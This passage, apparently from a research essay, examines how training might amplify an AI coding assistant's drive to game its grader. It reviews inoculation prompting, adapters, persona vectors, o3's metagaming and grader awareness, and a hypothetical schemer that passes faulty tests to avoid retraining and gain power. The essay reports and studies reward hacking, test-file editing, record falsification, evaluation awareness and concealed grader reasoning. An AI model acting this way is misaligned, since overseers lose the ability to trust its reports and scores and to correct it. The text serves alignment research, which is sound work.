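A cue can bring back the behaviour even when it contains no instruction to produce it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate risky advice with an invented word for a quarantined setting. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought back misaligned behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts recover more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those under the inoculation prompt.

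Betley's educational framing of insecure code probably works the same way. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with this framing still write insecure code. The system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" occasionally makes them give misaligned answers, but it doesn't have this effect on the original model. So a finding that inoculation left a disposition unchanged holds only for the prompts researchers tested.

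### Choosing which weights may learn

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where in the network each example can have an effect. Developers choose a mask $m(x)$ for each kind of example, a list with 1 for every weight the example may change and 0 for the others. The step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x)\odot\nabla L(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

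In the three-weight network from the discussion of coupling, rewarding formatting raised formatting by $1\eta$ and bug-fixing by $0.6\eta$. With a mask that lets formatting examples change only $u$, the weight that serves formatting alone, formatting rises by $0.4\eta$ and bug-fixing doesn't change. Formatting improves more slowly because the assistant can no longer get better at it by reading code better. A mask that lets formatting examples change only the shared weight $r$ is worse than no mask, because formatting rises by only $0.6\eta$ and bug-fixing still rises by $0.6\eta$.

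Developers can't label every example, so the method would be of limited use if it affected only labelled ones. Tan and colleagues say it causes traits to be "absorbed" into specific areas of the network. This makes sense if an area that already produces a behaviour leaves little error for other weights to correct on unlabelled examples of that behaviour.

Riché and colleagues use a related method with two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. They train the first adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, on data that can be unrelated to the task. They then freeze it and train the second on the task data with both attached. Finally, they discard the first adapter. Training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn a trait that the first already supplies.

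In one test, the task data was French written in a cipher, and the team wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the original model use a cipher it had never learned. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though it never saw unencoded French in training.

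Across nine such tasks, the plain adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and the models' answers stayed coherent, but the models learned less of the wanted trait than they did with inoculation prompting. A random adapter of the same size hardly helped, so attaching extra weights isn't enough. In three setups where inoculation prompting had left hidden cues, the plain adapter left none that Riché and colleagues could find, though versions that kept more of the wanted trait left some cues. The uncertainty in the averages is large, and the team doesn't claim to know how much better the adapters are.

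### Adding the trait's direction during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers could supply the unwanted trait as a persona vector. To find one, researchers have a model write answers with and without a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Preventative steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activations during fine-tuning, where $v$ is the direction associated with a trait, and stops adding it afterwards. If fitting the training data requires the activations to move by $\delta v$, the weights have to learn only the remaining $(\delta - \alpha)v$. When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$, the model still learns part of the trait. When $\alpha$ is larger, the weights learn to move the activations in the opposite direction, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

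Riché and colleagues included preventative steering in their comparison, using the same $\alpha$ for every task. On average, it preserved more of the wanted trait than the plain adapter but suppressed less of the unwanted one. It worked on two of the three tasks for which no prompt could reliably elicit the unwanted trait. Removing the unwanted direction during training gave a worse balance on average. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace, the narrow bad advice disappeared too.

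### Two persona vectors at once

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested whether each persona vector works like a slider that sets one trait. They used 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and added the vectors while the models wrote, without any training. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

Steering couldn't reliably increase many of the traits. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models and barely rose. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points on average. The standard procedure couldn't produce a vector for "evil" in that model because the model refused to write the examples.

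The team then added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, both at full strength, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, and steerable if it was weaker but steering could raise it.

| Pair | Both traits stay strong | One trait dominates | Both traits weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural and steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
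| Steerable and steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Conscientiousness combined well with agreeableness and with talkativeness. When the team combined evil with anger, sarcasm or flattery, both traits weakened. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for showing what a model does by default, what it can be pushed to do and what it resists.

The results also show the limits of predicting side effects from angles. The formula for a push implies that vectors with a positive cosine should strengthen each other. But pairs in which both traits weakened had an average cosine of 0.24, higher than the 0.13 for pairs in which both stayed strong. Two full-strength pushes may have moved the activations too far for a linear formula to apply. No pair with a natural trait collapsed, which counts against this explanation, but the team didn't test random vectors of the same length. The experiment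 also provides little evidence about P4, because it doesn't measure how much sarcasm changes when researchers steer only anger.

### Separable and separated

Two dispositions are separable if a permitted intervention can change one without changing the other, and they are separated by a training run if the run's own updates actually change one without changing the other. P4 requires that H and G be separated by training, because the competition argument is about what training does to a network when nobody is trying to keep them apart.

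Separability is a very weak condition if we allow any small change to the weights. Take the direction

$$d = \nabla s_G - \frac{K_{GH}}{K_{HH}}\,\nabla s_H$$

A small step along $d$ leaves bug-fixing unchanged and raises formatting by $\eta\,(K_{GG} - K_{GH}^2/K_{HH})$. This is $0.64\eta$ when the coupling is 0.6, and $0.02\eta$ when it is 0.99. The earlier mixture of reward and penalty isolated formatting by moving the weights along $d$. Such a step exists unless the two gradients are exactly parallel, which will almost never happen in a network with billions of weights. But ordinary training that rewards formatting moves the weights along $\nabla s_G$, which also raises bug-fixing.

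Developers can also create a separation where there was none. Suppose the coding assistant special-cases faulty tests regardless of the function's name. Developers could train it to stop doing so for functions whose names begin with A to M and to continue for the rest. They could then change how often it special-cases tests in one group without much effect on the other. This would not show that the assistant had two separate drives before the training.

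Results from gradient routing and adapters are therefore poor evidence about what a network contained beforehand. In gradient routing, the developers use a mask to decide in advance where each behaviour will go. In the cipher experiment, the original model couldn't use the cipher, so the team had to build the unit it later removed.

What counts as designed or ordinary training can also change. If a company adds inoculation prompts to all its training, those prompts become part of its ordinary training, and P4 might then hold for its models but not for a competitor's.

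### What a small intervention suggests

For inoculation prompting, it is more plausible that the network already distinguished the two dispositions than that training separated them. A sentence in a prompt changes no weights by itself, and it seems too small to create the distinction, even if it is enough to keep training on one disposition from changing the other.

Several results suggest that these instructions rely on distinctions the network has already learned. When Tan and colleagues replaced an effective instruction about subtly faulty code with a similar one that didn't mention the faults, the new one did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better during it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught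 Qwen that a character called Alice answers in German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but not in a model that had skipped the first stage.

The "evil" vector offers similar evidence. Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. At the best setting, that model's average evil score reached 62, so the model could already respond to this direction, although the standard procedure had failed to find it.

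These distinctions don't have to match the ones people draw. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls, which made it name owls as its favourite animal more often. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. The network seems to have separated the word "owl" from everything else, rather than a liking for owls from other likings.

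A model can also produce a behaviour on request without having a drive towards it, just as it can speak Spanish when asked without having any lasting tendency to speak it. Likewise, inoculation against special-casing shows that the coding assistant can distinguish a request to game the tests from a request for working code. The evidence for separate drives would be better if one instruction suppressed special-casing under every later prompt, including prompts that resemble the instruction.

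The most direct evidence that training can change some dispositions and leave others alone comes from experiments in which nobody was trying to do this. Deception rose in the fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B and in the models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat, while some other kinds of misalignment hardly changed. Neither experiment tested whether a model's willingness to help its user stayed the same while its interest in the score grew.

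## What "amplifying a training-gaming drive" can mean

To find out whether training amplified G, the coding assistant's drive to score well, researchers first have to decide what to measure. There are at least four things the claim could mean:

- Output: more of the assistant's answers contain reasoning about how to score well.
- Activation: the network's activations move further along a direction associated with the grader.
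- Influence: removing or altering G changes the assistant's choices more than it used to.
- Weights: the weights of the circuit that implements G get larger.

These can give conflicting answers even in a very small network. Suppose one unit in the assistant responds to signs of a grader. On the faulty date test, its activity is $a = v$, where $v$ is the weight leading into it. The log-odds that the assistant special-cases the test are $ua + k$, where $u$ is the weight leading out of the unit and $k$ is the strength of a habit that doesn't involve the unit: returning whatever result a test checks for. The log-odds that the assistant mentions the grader in its written reasoning are $a - 2$. Between two checkpoints, training changes $v$ from 1 to 2, $u$ from 2 to 1, and $k$ from −1 to 1.

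| Reading | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Answers that mention the grader | 27% | 50% |
| Activation | Activity of the unit | 1 | 2 |
| Influence | Drop in special-casing when $a$ is set to 0 | 46 points | 22 points |
| Weights | $\sqrt{v^2+u^2}$ | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Training amplified G according to the first two measures, weakened it according to the third and left it unchanged according to the fourth. Special-casing rose from 73 to 95 percent. The unit adds 2 to the log-odds at both checkpoints, so the habit accounts for the whole rise.

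### Reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI's o3 provides the best evidence on the output reading. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the released model occasionally wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. The 2026 post traced the reasoning to o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. During that run, the share of answers to alignment tests in which the model recognised the test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it was not being trained on alignment tasks.

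The post also measured metagaming, its term for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. It rose on both alignment and capability tests. In one answer the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts really show metagaming.

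Metagaming is different from acting on what the grader rewards. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it could falsify. Over the training run, it reasoned more and more about what the environment rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

The trend also depends on the inputs. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common over the run when OpenAI told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when the model was told that a low score would block it. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint both reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, so those tests alone would have suggested that almost nothing had changed.

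Researchers also have to check that they are counting the same thing at each checkpoint. Early in its training run, o3 rarely used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to oversight from outside the task. A count of these words would therefore mix a change in frequency with a change in meaning.

Even a reliable count would show only that the reasoning became more common during training. To show that reward for gaming caused the increase, researchers would need a second run from the same starting point with a grader that the model couldn't game. Wang and colleagues came close to this with a comparison model trained with a stricter grader.

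The output reading can also miss reasoning that the model no longer writes down. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

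### Grader awareness in activations

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) looked for cases where the model was aware of the grader but didn't say so. It used natural language autoencoders, which describe a network's activations in ordinary sentences. By this measure, grader awareness rose during the training of a slightly different version of Mythos 5, mainly in coding environments where the model was likely to exploit the grader. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning also found an increase but flagged far fewer episodes.

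To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic found directions for it by comparing activations on two prompts. One said the Assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that it was in training and would be graded. Steering against these directions lowered the model's reward. It also made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Steering mostly affected presentation and changed the solutions little. This is fairly good evidence that grader awareness affects what the model writes, but not that this awareness had become a strong drive to cheat.

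To say that activation has risen, researchers need a direction that represents the drive and a scale for measuring activity along it. Anthropic couldn't measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, possibly because the concept is too complex for their features. Its measures of evaluation awareness, a related property, agreed only weakly with one another. The scale matters because doubling a unit's activity while halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's behavior unchanged, as happened to the unit in the small example. Researchers could correct for this by comparing the activity with its level on ordinary transcripts from the same checkpoint.

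They would also have to specify the environments, since Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. A direction found at an early checkpoint might mean something else at a later one, so they should check that steering along it has similar effects at both. A comparison training run with graders that ignore presentation would then show whether rewarding presentation had caused the rise.

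### Influence over the choice

The influence reading is closest to what the competition argument requires, because it concerns how G affects the assistant's choices. Højmark and colleagues measured something like this influence by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. Besides their honesty test, they used three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

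As in the honesty test, they fine-tuned pairs of copies on opposing synthetic documents. In one set, the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double quotes, and in the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents had to describe both preferences because a helpful model that learned only the grader's might have inferred that users shared it and changed its code for their sake.

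On average across 14 coding tests, four successive o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the test documents set two of the other parties against each other. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

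The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the change seems broader than a habit of editing tests.

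Even with the inputs fixed, the answer depends on the unit of measurement. In the small example, setting the unit's activity to 0 reduced special-casing by 46 percentage points at the first checkpoint and 22 at the second, but reduced the log-odds by 2 at both. Percentage points are more useful to developers who want to know how much special-casing they would prevent. Log-odds are better for comparing checkpoints with different starting rates, which is why Højmark and colleagues averaged them across tests.

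How researchers alter G also matters. Setting weights to zero might show how much the assistant relies on a mechanism, whereas changing its beliefs about the grader shows whether it would follow the grader elsewhere. Neither result determines the other. Changing beliefs doesn't require researchers to find G inside two different checkpoints, but the concept of "the grader" must be much the same in both. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. Their evidence of an increase in reward-seeking comes from one training run, with no matching run in which gaming was not rewarded.

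### Growth in the circuit's weights

The weights reading is the most literal and probably the hardest to make definite. The assistant needs to read code to work out what a test checks, so someone has to decide whether the weights used for reading code belong to G. A weight can also grow while its effect shrinks, if the weights it feeds into have shrunk. In the small example, $v$ doubled and $u$ halved, so the unit's total effect on the log-odds did not change.

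If other circuits grew by the same amount, or if the circuit grew just as much in a run where gaming earned nothing, growth alone would be weak evidence about G. The weights may also have changed function. Singh and colleagues studied first-layer heads that supported copying at first and memory later, so larger weights in those heads at a late checkpoint would not have meant stronger copying. Researchers therefore need to fix the circuit's boundary and a measure of its size, and test on chosen inputs that it still does what it did before.

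### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the influence reading. It predicts which cognitive patterns will still influence an AI in deployment by tracing a causal chain. The AI's actions affect whether tests pass, passing tests affects its reward, and reward affects which patterns keep their influence into deployment. That influence then has consequences, such as power. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it favours lead to it having influence in deployment.

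If the grader is flawed, three kinds of pattern can be as fit as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want a later consequence, such as long-term power, and seek influence in deployment as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn full reward.

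In training, the best schemer and the best fitness-seeker would both make the date function accept 30 February. They could behave very differently in deployment, where a schemer would try to gain power and a fitness-seeker might continue to follow whatever earns approval. Predicting which one training produces therefore depends on other considerations, called implicit priors in the model. For example, many long-term goals lead to scheming, but a fitness-seeker doesn't have to work out why reward serves such a goal.

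Suppose special-casing becomes more common during training. From the model, we can infer that patterns favouring special-casing gained influence, but not that training-gaming did, because those patterns could be kludges. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that attributing motivations to an AI is a way of predicting its behaviour and makes no claim about mechanisms. This is in tension with its illustrative measure of influence, which requires removing something from the network, because a description of behaviour doesn't specify what to remove.

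The model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which its author has since said might be the main cause of AI motivations. The author also expects cultural processes to explain much of what AIs want, as they do for humans, once AIs can stay coherent for long enough. Motivations could then change during deployment, particularly if AIs have better memory and communicate with one another. If one copy of the coding assistant stored a note that high scores keep it in use, and other copies read the note, they might all start seeking high scores. Output and influence would rise without any change to the weights.

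### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a more detailed account of how the output reading could come true. It sorts answers into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability of the first kind, the expected reward in one environment is

$$J = pA + (1-p)B$$

where $A$ is the average reward of reward-seeking answers and $B$ is that of the others. The post calls $A$ the reward-seeking skill, $B$ the local skill and $A - B$ the skill gap.

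Training changes all three quantities. If $x$, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the log-odds of $p$, $A$ and $B$, following the gradient of $J$ changes them at the rates

$$\dot x = p(1-p)(A-B), \quad \dot y_A = \alpha_A\,p\,A(1-A), \quad \dot y_B = \alpha_B\,(1-p)\,B(1-B)$$

The learnability constants $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ set how fast each skill improves with use. Reward-seeking can therefore win either by scoring better from the start, if the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or by starting level and improving faster.

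When a model trains on several environments, a habit of considering what the grader will reward could transfer from one to another, whereas a trick for parsing dates probably wouldn't. If there are $N$ environments and a fraction $c$ of each one's effect on $x$ transfers to each of the others, $x$ changes $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast as it would without transfer.

A special case, whose calculation is not in the post, shows how much the number of environments can matter. Suppose $A$ stays at 0.9 and $B$ starts at 0.5, with $\alpha_B = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and no transfer of local skill. If reward-seeking starts at 1 percent of answers, it reaches only 1.02 percent with one environment before the local skill catches up, but 50 percent with 116 environments. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it takes about 1,140 environments to reach 50 percent. Whether it then stays common depends on whether the reward-seeking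 answers keep improving too.

The post's simulations show a similar pattern. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. These results assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another simplified model and also emphasises the starting point, because strategies that a model tries early can gain a growing lead.

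*Physics of RL* lists several unrealistic assumptions: every answer either is or isn't reward-seeking, a single number represents the tendency to reason about reward in each environment, the two skills don't affect each other, and transfers from different environments simply add up. The first two matter most here because they build in much of what P1 claims. Under them, $p$ can grow even if the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. For example, longer answers might score better and also mention the grader more often. Training would then increase $p$ even if deleting every mention of the grader would not change the scores.

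The assumption that the skills are independent matters for P4, because an assistant that reads code better can both help and game better. The post suggests that a better model would let local skill improve reward-seeking answers too, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A commenter suggests instead that if reward-seeking depends on local skill and has a drawback of its own, a network may do better to keep improving the local skill. The simplification of adding up transfers matters less here, because it mostly affects how many environments are needed.

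The post proposes testing the theory on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer. This would fairly test the theory's predictions about $p$, but to learn about G, researchers would also have to alter the reasoning and see whether the answers changed.

### Gaming as a plan or as a drive

Suppose the coding assistant is a schemer that wants power after deployment. When it meets the faulty date test, it reasons that honest code would lower its score and that a low score might lead developers to retrain it, so its code should accept 30 February. It may have no lasting tendency to seek high scores apart from its goal, its beliefs about training and its ability to plan. The schemer resembles the shared planner described earlier, except that its planner receives the target "gain power" and derives "pass the tests" from it.

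The tendency could also become independent, so that the assistant would pursue high scores even when they no longer led to power. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how a schemer that never needs to do anything in training except earn reward might turn into a reward-seeker as its unused tendencies fade. The two possibilities affect the four premises differently.

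| Premise | Gaming is a use of planning | Gaming is a drive of its own |
|---|---|---|
| P1: separable drives | The goal and the planner may be separable, but G is not an additional part | G may be separable from H |
| P2: updates strengthen the responsible drives | Updates may strengthen planning or knowledge of training without strengthening the goal | Updates may strengthen the pursuit of score itself |
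| P3: reward selects among drives | Any goal that leads to the same plan earns the same reward | G and H earn different rewards when tests are faulty, though their credit may depend on other parts |
| P4: rivals stay the same or weaken | Better planning can also serve H | G and H may still be coupled through shared skills |

I think the planning case is the harder one for the competition argument. Reward could make the assistant much better at gaming its training without favouring the desire for power over any other goal that leads to the same plan. Training would then have amplified a disposition to game by improving a planner that H can use too.

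Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of assistant respond to beliefs about what the grader rewards. A variant could instead alter beliefs about what scores affect. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the assistant on documents saying that scores determine which models developers deploy and retrain, and another on documents saying that scores have no such effect. If gaming is a plan for gaining power, the second copy should mostly stop gaming. If the assistant wants the score for its own sake, both copies should continue.

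A drop in gaming would be more informative than no change. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recall an implanted belief when asked directly and still fail to use it in a complicated task. If the second copy kept special-casing tests, it might want high scores for their own sake, or it might not have used its new belief that high scores no longer mattered.
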